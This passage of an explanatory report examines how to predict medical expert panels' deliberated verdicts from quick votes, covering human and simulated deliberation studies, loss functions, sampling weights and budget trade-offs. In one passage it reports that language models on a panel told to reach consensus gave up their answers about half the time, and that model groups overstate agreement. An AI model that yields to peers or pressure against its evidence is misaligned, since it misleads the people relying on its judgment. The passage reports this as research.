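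Another 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in text chats of two to four people, for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. After the discussion, their accuracy was 62.2% and they were more confident. When people discussed the debate with two AI models instead of other people, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was also not statistically significant.

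Simply counting votes did at least as well. The researchers sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the judge's stated confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%. Across the pooled judges, 74.0% of final answers given with a confidence of at least 75 were right, compared with 61.3% of all final answers.

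Talking may have helped in Buenos Aires and not here because the Buenos Aires groups pooled what each member happened to know, whereas these judges had all just read the same transcript and had less to tell each other. If so, the invented panel's rule that members do their own searches is a good one, because each physician may arrive with a paper that the others haven't seen. The evidence is indirect, however. The judges were lay people, their chats were short, and no subject expert had checked the statements.

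The researchers in the same study also tried AI models as judges, with much less success. When the models' instructions contained no planted belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79% (not quite statistically significant), and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers also built panels of models, giving each model a correct or mistaken general belief in its instructions. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy dropped from 49.0% to 44.0%. Models in the minority gave up their answer 53.8% of the time under that rule, compared with 25.1% when they were free to disagree.

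Larger panels didn't help. Discussion did improve panels of seven that mixed different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but those models also had different personas, so the source of the improvement is unclear. There may also have been a conflict between keeping the belief the models' instructions gave them and revising it, which a human panel doesn't face in that form. Even so, the drop under forced consensus is a reason to be careful with any rule that makes a panel talk until it agrees.

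### Experts who stay apart, or agree too easily

People can also agree for bad reasons. Navajas and colleagues cite a large literature on herding, in which people copy one another and their errors become correlated. In some of those experiments, just seeing other people's answers made the crowd less accurate. Their own groups did better, but not purely by reasoning. The students were asked how they had reached agreement. On each question, they rated following whoever sounded more confident between 6.0 and 6.9 out of 10, second only to sharing arguments.

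Some medical grading procedures build in deference to seniority. A common rule lets a third, usually more senior, grader decide whenever the first two disagree. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models* (2026), two gum specialists disagreed on 12 cases and settled 5 by discussion. A third specialist with longer experience decided the other 7, but for data-protection reasons saw only written summaries, while the first two had seen the full charts and X-rays. Seniority rules always produce a label, but on the hardest items that label is one person's opinion.

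Experts can deliberate at length and barely change their views. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about catastrophe from AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with excellent track records. They read, wrote and talked for eight weeks, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Over that time, the worried group's median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a near-permanent collapse by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

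Little of even that small movement came from the discussion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the growing public attention to AI risk. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap either. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of podcast arguments about AI risk, concludes from this project and its own material that such disputes mostly concern causes and forecasts rather than morals. Even so, new evidence may not settle them soon, since the best question the project's participants found that would resolve by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

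*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann that perfectly rational people must have the same estimates if they start from the same prior probabilities and have common knowledge of one another's rationality and current estimates. Real experts don't start from the same priors, so the theorem doesn't rule out disagreement between them. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

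Track records don't make it easy to choose a side. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on an earlier exercise that the same institute ran with 169 participants. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the star forecasters and the subject experts were about equally accurate.

Forecasts for 2100 are an extreme case; physicians judging a drug combination, for example, can at least look up trials. But scientists who have run joint experiments with their rivals also report limited changes in belief. In the survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% said they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated.

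### Recording "still divided" as a verdict

Some panels will therefore finish without agreeing, and the developer needs a way to store that result. The moderators in Buenos Aires wrote an X if their group failed to agree within the minute. The invented panel always has a majority because it has five members and two possible votes, so a final vote of three to two for "unsound" enters the data the same way as a unanimous one. The developer can keep the majority rule but store the count beside the verdict and mark every three-to-two result "still divided".

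The count can also serve as a training target. If a share *s* of the final votes was for "unsound" and the predictor's estimate of that share is *p*, a standard training loss is

L(p) = −s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = s. With a three-to-two vote, the predictor does best by answering 60%. If the developer rounds the vote up to a plain "unsound", s becomes 1 and training pushes the predictor towards certainty on a question that split the panel.

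This share can differ from the probability of the verdict. Suppose every panel the developer could convene would vote three to two for "unsound". The expected share is 60%, but the verdict is certain. If instead 60% of panels would unanimously say "unsound" and the rest would unanimously say "sound", the expected share and the probability of an "unsound" verdict are both 60%. A predictor should therefore estimate the two numbers separately. Krause and colleagues similarly trained one model to predict the grades from two sources as separate outputs.

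In their written reasons, members should say what would change their minds. One physician may want to know the patient's kidney function, another may distrust the later trials, and a third may think that a longer life is worth some kidney damage. The specification's rule on missing facts already covers the first case. More evidence might settle the second, but no trial can settle the third, because it is a difference in values.

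Discarding the items that divide experts would be a mistake. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (2024), experts were unanimous on only about half of the video clips. The clips that divided them also tended to divide a separate crowd of labellers, with a correlation of 0.70, so much of the disagreement came from the clips themselves. Where at least 80% of the crowd agreed, its label matched the experts' consensus 96% of the time. A developer who kept only such items would be auditing an easier task, and the results would look better than they should.

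Two panels may unanimously reach opposite verdicts if discussion pushes panels toward different conclusions, as it did in Buenos Aires. So the developer's repeat panels should include some answers on which the first panel was unanimous.

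## Training a model to predict slow verdicts from fast votes

After the 400 deliberations in the invented example, 5,600 answers still have only five quick votes each. The developer wants a model to predict the missing verdicts, but can train it on only 200 of the 400 verdicts because the other 200 form the audit sample.

### The procedure in order

The developer first draws answers at random from the kind of material the predictor will have to label, since a predictor trained on exam-style cases may do badly on messages from real patients. Physicians then vote on every answer before any panel meets, because someone who has heard a panel's verdict can no longer give an uninformed vote. Next, panels deliberate on a random subset of the answers. Each deliberation yields a training example whose input x is the question, the answer and the five votes, and whose target Y is 1 if the panel concluded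 "unsound" and 0 if it concluded "sound".

Training adjusts the predictor to make some penalty, or loss, as small as possible over the examples. A common choice is squared error, (Y − p)², where p is the predictor's estimate. If m is the true probability of "unsound" given x, the average squared error is

E[(Y − p)² | x] = m(1 − m) + (m − p)².

The predictor can't change the first term, and the second is zero when p = m, so it does best by reporting the expected verdict. If m is 70% for the drug combination, an estimate of 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, while an estimate of 100% "unsound" has 0.30. Under absolute error, |Y − p|, the 100% estimate would do best, and the developer wouldn't learn that the verdict was in doubt.

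The logarithmic loss used earlier for vote shares also has its minimum at the true probability, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If the predictor gives a verdict a 1% chance and the panel then reaches it, the squared error is 0.98 and the logarithmic loss is 4.6. With 200 examples, a few such cases could dominate the training, which is a reason to prefer squared error here. Even a perfect predictor has an average squared error of m(1 − m), which is about 0.074 if each panel reaches the usual verdict with probability 0.92, as assumed before.

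Ought suggests also using quick judgments as a regularizer during training, which keeps a model from fitting its few slow labels too closely. For example, the predictor could first learn to predict all 30,000 votes from the text of the answers, and then train on the 200 verdicts. It would learn from the votes what physicians tend to object to, but also their shared errors, which the verdicts would have to correct.

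Before testing the predictor, the developer must decide what to hold out. Several of the 6,000 answers may respond to the same patient's question. If the predictor trains on one of them and is tested on another, it can score well just by memorizing that a panel disliked a particular drug combination. The developer should therefore put all answers to a question on the same side of the split. If the predictor will later score a chatbot's answers on new subjects, the developer should also hold out whole topics, for example by training without any kidney cases and testing only on those. Repeating this for each topic reuses the same 200 verdicts, so it takes no more expert time.

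### Choosing which answers to deliberate on

Discussion seems most likely to change three-to-two votes, so a developer who can hold only a few deliberations may want to reserve them for those cases. But the predictor's training data would then include no examples of a panel overturning a clear majority. The drug combination, for instance, would not go to a panel because its vote was four to one.

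Suppose, again using invented figures, that 2,000 of the 6,000 answers split three to two, and that deliberation would reverse the majority on 40% of those and 10% of the rest. It would then reverse 1,200 majorities, or 20% of the total. If a predictor trained only on the close splits, 40% of the majorities in its training data would be reversed. Applying that rate to the 4,000 clear majorities would give 1,600 reversals instead of 400. A flexible model might predict a lower reversal rate for clear majorities, but it would have no data on how much lower.

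The developer can still favour close splits, as long as every answer has a known chance of selection. Deliberating on 8% of the close splits and 1% of the rest gives 160 and 40 verdicts. Each verdict then counts in training in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, 12.5 times for a close split and 100 times for a clear majority. If panels reverse 64 of the 160 and 4 of the 40, the weighted share of reversals is

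(64 × 12.5 + 4 × 100) / 6,000 = 20%,

whereas the unweighted share is 34%. The drawback is that 40 verdicts now stand for 4,000 answers. Two extra reversals among them, by pure luck, would raise the weighted share to 23%.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, use the same weighting to estimate the average rating an expensive rater would give, by combining some of that rater's ratings with those of a cheap rater. Their method makes the chance of buying an expensive rating for an item rise with the square root of the cheap rater's expected squared error on it, up to 100%. Disagreement among voters is only a rough guide to that error, because it doesn't reveal errors the voters share.

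### The 2018 experiment

The most direct attempt to predict slow judgments from fast ones is still the 2018 project by Evans and colleagues. They recruited volunteers on social media who wanted to get better at judging probabilities, and gave them two tasks. In Fermi comparisons, volunteers judged, without looking anything up, whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They had 15 seconds to give a probability, 60 more to revise it, and another 180 to revise it again. In the second task, they used a search engine to judge claims by American politicians and journalists, in periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The project collected 18,577 judgments on 2,379 Fermi questions and 7,974 judgments on 1,769 political claims.

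The algorithms had to predict a particular person's final judgment on a particular question. Participants didn't discuss the questions, so the target was one person's considered opinion, not a panel's verdict. The researchers hid most of the slow judgments during training to imitate a developer who has few of them. Under the heaviest masking, only about 3% of person-question pairs kept their slow judgment. The errors below are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

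| Method | Fermi, all slow labels | Fermi, about 3% | Politics, all slow labels | Politics, about 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorization | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Always guessing 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

With all the slow labels, the best method reduced the error of a constant 50% guess by 29% on Fermi questions and 10% on political claims. With 97% of the slow labels hidden, the reductions were 19% and 7%, so about two-thirds of a modest improvement remained. The loss may have been this small because people seldom changed their minds much, which would make a fast judgment nearly as good a label as a slow one. The result is therefore less encouraging for a developer with 200 verdicts if many cases are like the drug combination, where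 the verdict overturned the vote.

The test design also makes the results hard to interpret. Evans and colleagues chose the test judgments at random, so the same people and questions appeared in training, which makes prediction easier. But for 80% of the test cases, they removed the person's own fast judgment on that question. Because the approach relies on those judgments, the results may understate how well they predict slow ones.

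The hierarchical regression pooled everyone's judgments on a question and did not use the question's wording or information about who was answering. It can't predict anything about a question nobody has answered yet.

The researchers also tried two "clairvoyant" models that had access to the correct answers. One predicted that everybody would give the correct answer with full confidence. Its errors were 0.216 on Fermi questions and 0.242 on politics, much worse than always guessing 50%. The other predicted the average probability that people gave to true statements when a statement was true, and the average they gave to false statements when it was false. Its errors were 0.111 on Fermi questions and 0.112 on politics, where it beat every method without access to the answers. Access to the correct answers therefore helped predict people's judgments only when the model also accounted for how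 often people were right and how confident they were.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, for three reasons. First, slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped, so they recommended tasks that need more thought and research. Second, differences between people were hard to tell from noise, and the best two-thirds of participants may not have differed in skill at all. The median participant had answered only five questions, so more data per person was needed. Third, each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for a model to learn from the wording which ones people would find hard.

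A medical panel avoids the first problem, since thirty expert-hours and a literature search give its members plenty of opportunity to change their minds. The second matters less, because the hypothetical developer needs to predict the verdict of a panel from a known pool, not model each physician. The third is worse, because the developer has 200 verdicts, less than a tenth of the number of Fermi questions.

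An unnamed presenter's slides about the project, also titled *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, list the failure to identify the very good labellers as a limitation and suggest recording each step of people's deliberation, including their web searches. This would add little work for a panel, which already has to write down its reasons. A log showing that the panel changed its mind after finding two particular trials would be more informative than the verdict alone, because the predictor could learn to look for similar trials on other questions.

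### What language models change

Language models help mainly with the shortage of questions. In 2018, Evans and colleagues found it difficult to train them on such a small dataset without overfitting. A current model has already learned a lot of medicine and can process the question, the answer and the votes, so it only has to learn from the 200 verdicts how this panel's conclusions differ from what it would otherwise predict. Its training data may even include the two later trials. But the clairvoyant models are a warning here too, because a language model that outputs its own conclusion about the drug combination will mispredict every panel that fails to find those trials.

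Despite this, almost no published work seems to have repeated the experiment with experts, real deliberations and a recent language model. Many studies with similar-sounding aims predict something else. *QuMAB* (2025), for example, models individual annotators to predict a "consensus", but this consensus is a majority vote over the model's predictions for each annotator.

Work on model judges suggests that prediction will be hardest on items that split the panel, which are where a developer most needs help. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation and a language model tried to match the winning label. With a two-way score, its agreement was 0.93 where all five people agreed, 0.80 where three or four did, and 0.755 where only two did. In *TenetBench* (2026), a test of language models against professional codes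 of ethics, a model judge matched labels settled by a human adjudicator well, with chance-corrected agreement above 0.80 on whether an answer violated a norm and above 0.70 on two other scales. However, a single person had decided a quarter of the norm-violation ratings, so the judge was partly matching one adjudicator.

*A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* comes closer to medicine. Its specialised model outperformed human adjudicators at identifying events such as deaths and hospital stays from 1,046 accounts of interviews with trial patients. But that task depends on reading the account correctly, so the result is little evidence of whether a model can predict how experts would weigh conflicting trials.

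Scientific peer review is perhaps the best existing source of paired judgments, because some conferences keep reviewers' scores from before and after authors reply. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) found that the overall score changed after the reply in 29.7% of reviews, but by more than half a point in only 5.5%. Among language models predicting scores from the review text, a 27-billion-parameter model did best on the initial scores and a 9-billion-parameter model did best on the revised scores. A developer who mixes fast votes and slow verdicts in one set of labels could therefore choose the wrong model.

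*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) used a regression to predict whether reviewers at a machine-learning conference would raise, lower or keep their scores. The initial score and the other reviewers' average were among the most important inputs, which is encouraging because the invented predictor also starts from votes. But the regression could also use the authors' replies, which are part of the deliberation. Replies that clarified a point with evidence helped to raise scores, while evasive ones tended to leave them unchanged. The invented predictor has to make its estimate without any deliberation.

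A language model could also act out the deliberation, with one copy playing each physician. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) simulated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over. Each simulated member started from the answer a real participant had given before the discussion. Among the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups reached full agreement. The simulated versions did so 85.2% of the time in the model's chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode. When the cards showed ordinary words instead of the usual letters and numbers, 74.0% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer.

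A developer who simulated the medical panel this way would probably see too many unanimous verdicts and too few three-to-two ones. Using a mix of different models might help. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that discussion improved group judgments more than simple averaging did when the models came from three different companies. But that result concerns accuracy, and a simulated panel that is right more often than the physicians can still predict their conclusions poorly.

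### Evidence that only the grader has

The panel's written reasons, and the trials it found, are available for the 200 training answers but not for the 5,600 that still need labels. The learning theorist Vladimir Vapnik called such material *privileged information*, meaning extra information that helps a learner during training but is absent afterwards. If the developer includes the reasons in the predictor's input, the predictor will learn to read the verdict off them and will predict poorly without them. The developer can avoid this by making the reasons part of the target, so that the predictor learns to write the likely reasons and then the verdict from the question, answer and votes alone.

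Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Graders should cheat*, borrow Vapnik's term for a different arrangement. They give a grading model material that the graded models never see, such as a reference answer, guidelines for the particular question or saved search results. They add this material to the grader's instructions and train no models. On RewardBench, which tests whether a grader prefers the same response as people, this raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 88.1% to 94.4%. On 136 comparisons of solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems, the best grader's rank correlation with human experts rose by 0.37, to 0.71. A simple program that checked only the final answers reached 0.60.

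Some of these gains are probably inflated. The researchers derived many of the RewardBench guidelines from rated responses in the same benchmark, so the graders had some information about the standard they had to meet. They also describe deriving guidelines for Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, from people's ratings on the same questions. But the basic finding is believable, because the largest improvement on Vibe-Eval came from reference answers that were already part of the dataset, and human graders also did better with the extra material. The extra evidence didn't remove every bias. The share of the Gemini grader's errors on Vibe-Eval that a preference for its own responses could explain rose from 43.3% to 45.5%.

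In the clinical example, a grader given the two later trials could mark down the drug combination without a panel, while the chatbot would have to find the trials itself. But someone must first find the trials for the grader. If a physician spent two hours searching for each answer, the whole set would take 12,000 hours, which is the entire deliberation budget. An automatic search would cost far less, but if it missed the trials, the grader would approve the combination with more confidence than it would have without the search.

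### Spending on votes or on deliberations

One deliberation takes 30 expert-hours, the same time as 180 ten-minute votes. For the same money, the developer could buy five votes on each of 36 more answers. A vote helps the predictor only to the extent that it adds new information about the verdict, and another 180 votes on the drug combination itself would mostly repeat the first panel's shared error.

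Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) show in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* that, with an ideal predictor, one more vote reduces logarithmic loss by the amount of information it carries about the target, given everything already known. They also measured this reduction on three sets of conversations that annotators had labelled for emotion. When predicting one annotator's label from the others', the second vote reduced the loss by 32% to 38% as much as the first. Physicians judging drugs may differ from annotators judging emotions, but votes from physicians who share a blind spot should lose value at least as quickly.

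A small model shows how this affects the invented budget. The audit takes 6,000 of the 17,000 hours, which leaves 11,000 for votes and training deliberations. Let R(k) be the average squared error that would remain with k votes per answer and unlimited training data. With n training verdicts, a simple linear predictor that has d quantities to learn has an error of roughly

R(k) × (1 + d/n).

Suppose R is 0.22 without votes, the first vote lowers it by 0.06, each later vote lowers it by a third as much as the one before, and d is 20.

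| Votes per answer | Hours spent on votes | Training deliberations | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 366 | 0.232 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 333 | 0.170 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 266 | 0.143 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 200 | 0.143 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 33 | 0.209 |

On these assumptions, the developer's plan of five votes is no better than three, and both are much better than the extremes. A predictor with more to learn needs more verdicts, so if d were 60, three votes would beat five, 0.163 to 0.169. These numbers are made up, but after a pilot of perhaps fifty deliberations, the developer could replace them with real ones by checking how much each extra vote improves the prediction.

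Evidence on this trade-off is scarce. In the pilot for the 2018 project, which used 500 questions per task, Evans kept the total cost of human work fixed and varied the mix of judgments. One mix had almost ten of the quickest judgments for every slower one, and the other had about two. He concluded that giving people time for research or calculation helped the models. People's accuracy rose from 59% for the quickest judgments to 79% for the slowest on Fermi questions, and from 56% to 65% on political claims, so the slower judgments contained more information. But they took minutes rather than thirty hours, and the models were predicting the correct answer or a fact-checker's rating instead of a panel's verdict.

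Theory favours buying at least some cheap labels. *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?* (2026) considers cheap labels that each combine K detailed ones. For example, a single vote on a medical answer might combine separate verdicts on its diagnosis, drug and dose. The cheap labels are worth part of the budget if they provide more than K times as much information per unit of cost as the detailed ones, after allowing for how the parts are weighted. If a vote combined three equally weighted parts and a deliberation cost 180 times as much as a vote, votes would be worth buying unless their noise variance was more than 20 times that of a deliberation. But the rule treats errors as random noise, so it would overrate votes that share an error.

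The best mix also depends on what the developer wants to know. If the only question is what share of the chatbot's answers are sound, the formula from Angelopoulos and colleagues gives the fraction of answers to deliberate on as

p = √[(c / C) × E / (V − E)],

where c and C are the costs of a panel vote and a deliberation, E is the squared error of the vote-based estimate, and V is the variance of the verdicts. With c/C at 1/36, E at 0.13 and V at 0.24, which corresponds to 40% of answers being unsound, p is about 18%. The 17,000 hours would then pay for votes on about 2,700 answers and deliberations on about 490 of them. The invented developer deliberates on under 7% because the aim is to label all 6,000 answers, and the predictor needs votes on every one.

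## Estimating informed verdicts without a deliberation

Producing the 200 verdicts that train the hypothetical predictor takes 6,000 expert-hours. A developer who can't pay for that, or can't convene a panel at all, can estimate what an informed panel would conclude in two cheaper ways. The first is a regression on survey answers, which political scientists use to estimate what voters would want if they knew more. The second is to have language models simulate the panel.

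### Setting everyone's knowledge to the top

Larry Bartels, Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter, and Scott Althaus developed the regression method in the 1990s. The analyst needs each respondent's opinion on some policy, their score on a factual quiz about politics, and background details such as education and income. A regression estimates how opinion varies with knowledge, background, and the interaction of the two, which allows knowledge to matter more for some kinds of people than for others. The analyst then sets everyone's quiz score to the maximum, leaves their background as it is, predicts each person's opinion from the fitted model, and averages the predictions.

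In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), Althaus applied this method to policy questions from American election surveys of 1988 and 1992. He found that polls can misrepresent the public because people know little about politics on average and some groups know much more than others. The public looked more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would if everyone were equally well informed. In later work, Althaus put the average gap between surveyed and simulated opinion at 6.5 percentage points, which is enough to reverse a close result. *Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package*, a guide to software for the method, describes a model of the British referendum on EU membership in which a majority of informed voters choose to remain. It also mentions simulations in which informed voters would probably have changed the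 outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

Suppose the developer asks all 60 physicians in the pool about another answer, which recommends a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys. Each physician votes on the answer and takes a short quiz on prescribing in kidney disease. Those who pass the quiz count as informed.

| | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
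| Share of the pool | 60% | 40% |
| Share who are informed | 30% | 80% |
| Approval among the ill-informed | 70% | 50% |
| Approval among the informed | 40% | 45% |

With k = 1 for an informed physician and s = 1 for a specialist (and 0 otherwise), the regression would recover

P(approve) = 0.70 − 0.30k − 0.20s + 0.25ks.

The last term is the interaction. Being informed lowers approval by 30 points among generalists but by only 5 among specialists. The actual vote is a mixture of informed and ill-informed opinion:

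0.6 × (0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 70%) + 0.4 × (0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 50%) = 55%.

Setting k to 1 for everybody gives

0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 45% = 42%.

A narrow majority in favour has become a clear majority against. A regression without the interaction would give 44%, because it applies one average effect of knowledge to both groups. Dropping the ill-informed votes would give 43%, but 64% of the remaining voters would be specialists, so the figure would describe a different pool. These differences are small here but would grow if informed generalists and informed specialists disagreed more.

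The 60 votes take ten expert-hours, a third of the time one deliberation takes, but the estimate they give is imprecise because it depends heavily on about 11 informed generalists. Its standard error is about ten percentage points, so the votes are compatible with informed approval anywhere from 22% to 62%. Political scientists avoid this problem by surveying thousands of people. The developer could instead combine votes on many answers, but only if knowledge has a similar effect on all of them.

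The 42% is also a share of individual opinions, but the developer wants the verdict of a panel of five. If each member independently had a 42% chance of voting in favour, about 35% of randomly drawn panels would have a majority in favour. The regression does not model the effect of discussion among the five members.

### When informed people differ in other ways

Informed and ill-informed physicians may differ in ways that the developer hasn't measured. Perhaps the informed generalists are cautious by temperament, which led them to read the warnings about blood thinners and would have led them to reject the answer even if they had read nothing. Teaching the other generalists about kidneys would then change no votes, and 61% of generalists would still approve. With 45% of specialists approving, the informed verdict would be about 55% in favour. The 60 votes are as consistent with this explanation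 as with the one that gives 42%.

In *Do we live in a 'Post-Truth' era?*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2021) sets out his causal assumptions in a diagram, so that readers can see exactly which ones they dispute. He uses American election surveys from 2004 to 2016 and controls for gender, education, income and union membership, because each probably affects both what people know and what they prefer. He leaves out party allegiance, although political scientists usually include it. People may choose a party after learning what the parties stand for, and in that case controlling for it would hide part of the effect of knowledge. When he adds party as a check, the results are almost identical.

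A medical developer would face the same choice about whether to control for prescribing habits. A physician who has read about the risk of bleeding may have stopped giving the drug to such patients, so controlling for the habit would hide some of the reading's effect. But physicians may also read more about the drugs they prescribe, in which case not controlling for the habit would also bias the estimate. The developer could ask physicians what they prescribed before the relevant research appeared, if they can remember.

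The quiz matters as much as the controls. Ahlstrom-Vij measured knowledge with four questions: which party had held the House of Representatives, and who were its Speaker, the Vice President and the Chief Justice. Someone can form a sensible view on gun laws without knowing any of the answers. He relies on Delli Carpini and Keeter's finding that people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others, so a short quiz can indicate broad political knowledge. Medicine is more specialised, and an excellent cardiologist may know little about dialysis. *Attitudes to biotechnology*, which applies the regression to opinions on genetic research, measures general scientific knowledge and knowledge of genetics separately. A topic-specific measure, like the one for genetics, suits a medical panel better, though the developer would need a new quiz for each topic.

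A more serious limit for this purpose is that, even with a perfect quiz, the method can't correct an error that everyone shares. It can only correct mistakes that the better informed avoid. *Attitudes to biotechnology* estimates what opinion would be if everyone knew as much as the best-informed members of the public at the time. A regression can't reliably go further, because it has no data on people who know more. If nobody in the pool had read the two later trials on the drug combination, raising everyone to the top score wouldn't reveal the harm, and the estimate would probably still favour the combination. A developer who knew enough to put the trials in the quiz could send them to the physicians instead.

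### Checking the regression against a real deliberation

Deliberative polling, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, provides a test of the regression. Organisers interview a random sample of the public, then bring the participants together for a few days to read briefing material, talk in small moderated groups and question experts. They then ask the participants for their opinions again. *Considered Opinions*, an account of such polls in Britain, describes the aim as narrowing the gap between actual and well-informed opinion. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) recommend the method as a replacement for thought experiments because researchers can watch what people do instead of stipulating what ideal citizens would do.

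Participants' opinions do change in deliberative polls. *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) found that participants in a three-day poll before the 2009 European elections became more liberal on immigration and greener on climate change compared with a control group. It is harder to say what changed their opinions, because they received information, discussion and the attention of experts together. According to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*, Fishkin found significant change on 72% of 58 attitude measures from nine national polls. This percentage doesn't show how large the changes were, and many could be small.

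Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, used both methods to estimate informed opinion in the same sample of people and got broadly similar results. Both methods indicated that knowledge strongly affects individuals' preferences across a range of prominent policies. Most of these individual effects cancelled out because knowledge moved different people in opposite directions. Collective opinion therefore generally shifted only modestly, though the shifts were substantial on a significant minority of issues.

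This is encouraging for the regression, since people who had deliberated ended up roughly where it predicted. However, a method that always predicted no change would also come close on the issues where collective opinion barely moved. A developer needs the regression and deliberation to agree on the minority of issues with large shifts, because that is where the informed verdict differs from the vote. Sturgis also studied the general public, whose political knowledge varies widely. Physicians on a panel are more alike, so the regression has less variation to use.

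### Letting language models deliberate

A simulated panel takes no expert time, so a developer could run one for each of the 6,000 answers. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, researchers including Navajas adapted the Buenos Aires procedure to three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first answered a question alone. Groups of three then talked in a simulated chat room, in messages of about seven words, until all three declared the same answer or ten rounds had passed. The models couldn't see each other's opening answers, so they could share information only through the chat. Afterwards each model answered again in private.

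In the first study, the models estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar from 14 photographs, with true counts between 38 and 589. The error was the squared difference between the logarithms of the estimate and the true count, which penalizes an estimate of double the true number as much as an estimate of half. Averaging a group's three opening estimates gave an error of 0.195, while the answer the group agreed on had an error of 0.164, about 16% lower. Showing the models each other's numbers without discussion also helped, but less. The panels were still poor at the task, since an error of 0.164 corresponds to a typical estimate that is off by a factor of about 2.5.

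The second study is closer to expert grading. The models rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, which had accepted half of them for oral presentation and rejected the rest. The ratings each group agreed on matched the conference's decisions better than the average of its opening ratings did, but only by a quarter of a standard deviation. The sample left out papers that NeurIPS accepted without an oral presentation, which are presumably harder to judge. The papers may also have been in the models' training data, although the researchers removed the author names and acknowledgements.

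In both studies, discussion among three copies of one model gave no reliable improvement over averaging. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so discussion corrects few of them. A developer therefore can't simulate five physicians by running one model five times under different names.

Mixing models can make the group less accurate, because some models are weaker than others. Google's model alone was more accurate than the mixed groups at counting disks, and Anthropic's alone was more accurate on the papers. The researchers argue that nobody could have known in advance which model would do best, and that a mixed group performs well anyway. That is a good argument for a developer who has no verdicts to test the models on. A developer with even a few dozen real deliberations could find out which model comes closest to their verdicts, and might do better to use that one alone.

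Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested larger models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 202 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Each model read the other two models' forecasts and reasons once, instead of chatting with them, and then revised its own. The table gives the logarithmic loss of each group's median forecast (lower is better).

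| Group | Information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 |

The pattern agrees with the disk and peer-review studies, but the evidence is weak. Only the improvement in the first row, about 4%, was statistically significant, and it would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for four comparisons. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* also includes a study of forecasts for 44 group winners and knockout matches at the 2026 football World Cup. Discussion among different models again beat averaging, and the groups' forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from a betting market's. Here too, Google's model alone beat the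 groups.

Schneider and Schramm expected discussion to help most when the models held different information, because they could pool it. Discussion helped about the same amount whether or not their information differed. The extra information, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had summarised from forecasters' comments, did not significantly improve the forecasts even before discussion, perhaps because the summaries left out whatever was useful. The study therefore provides little evidence about pooling information, and the World Cup models had no search tool. The benefit in these experiments probably came from models comparing their reasoning. To overturn the vote on the drug combination, a simulated panel would need to search for the two later trials or already know about them from training.

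### Matching the vote or matching the informed verdict

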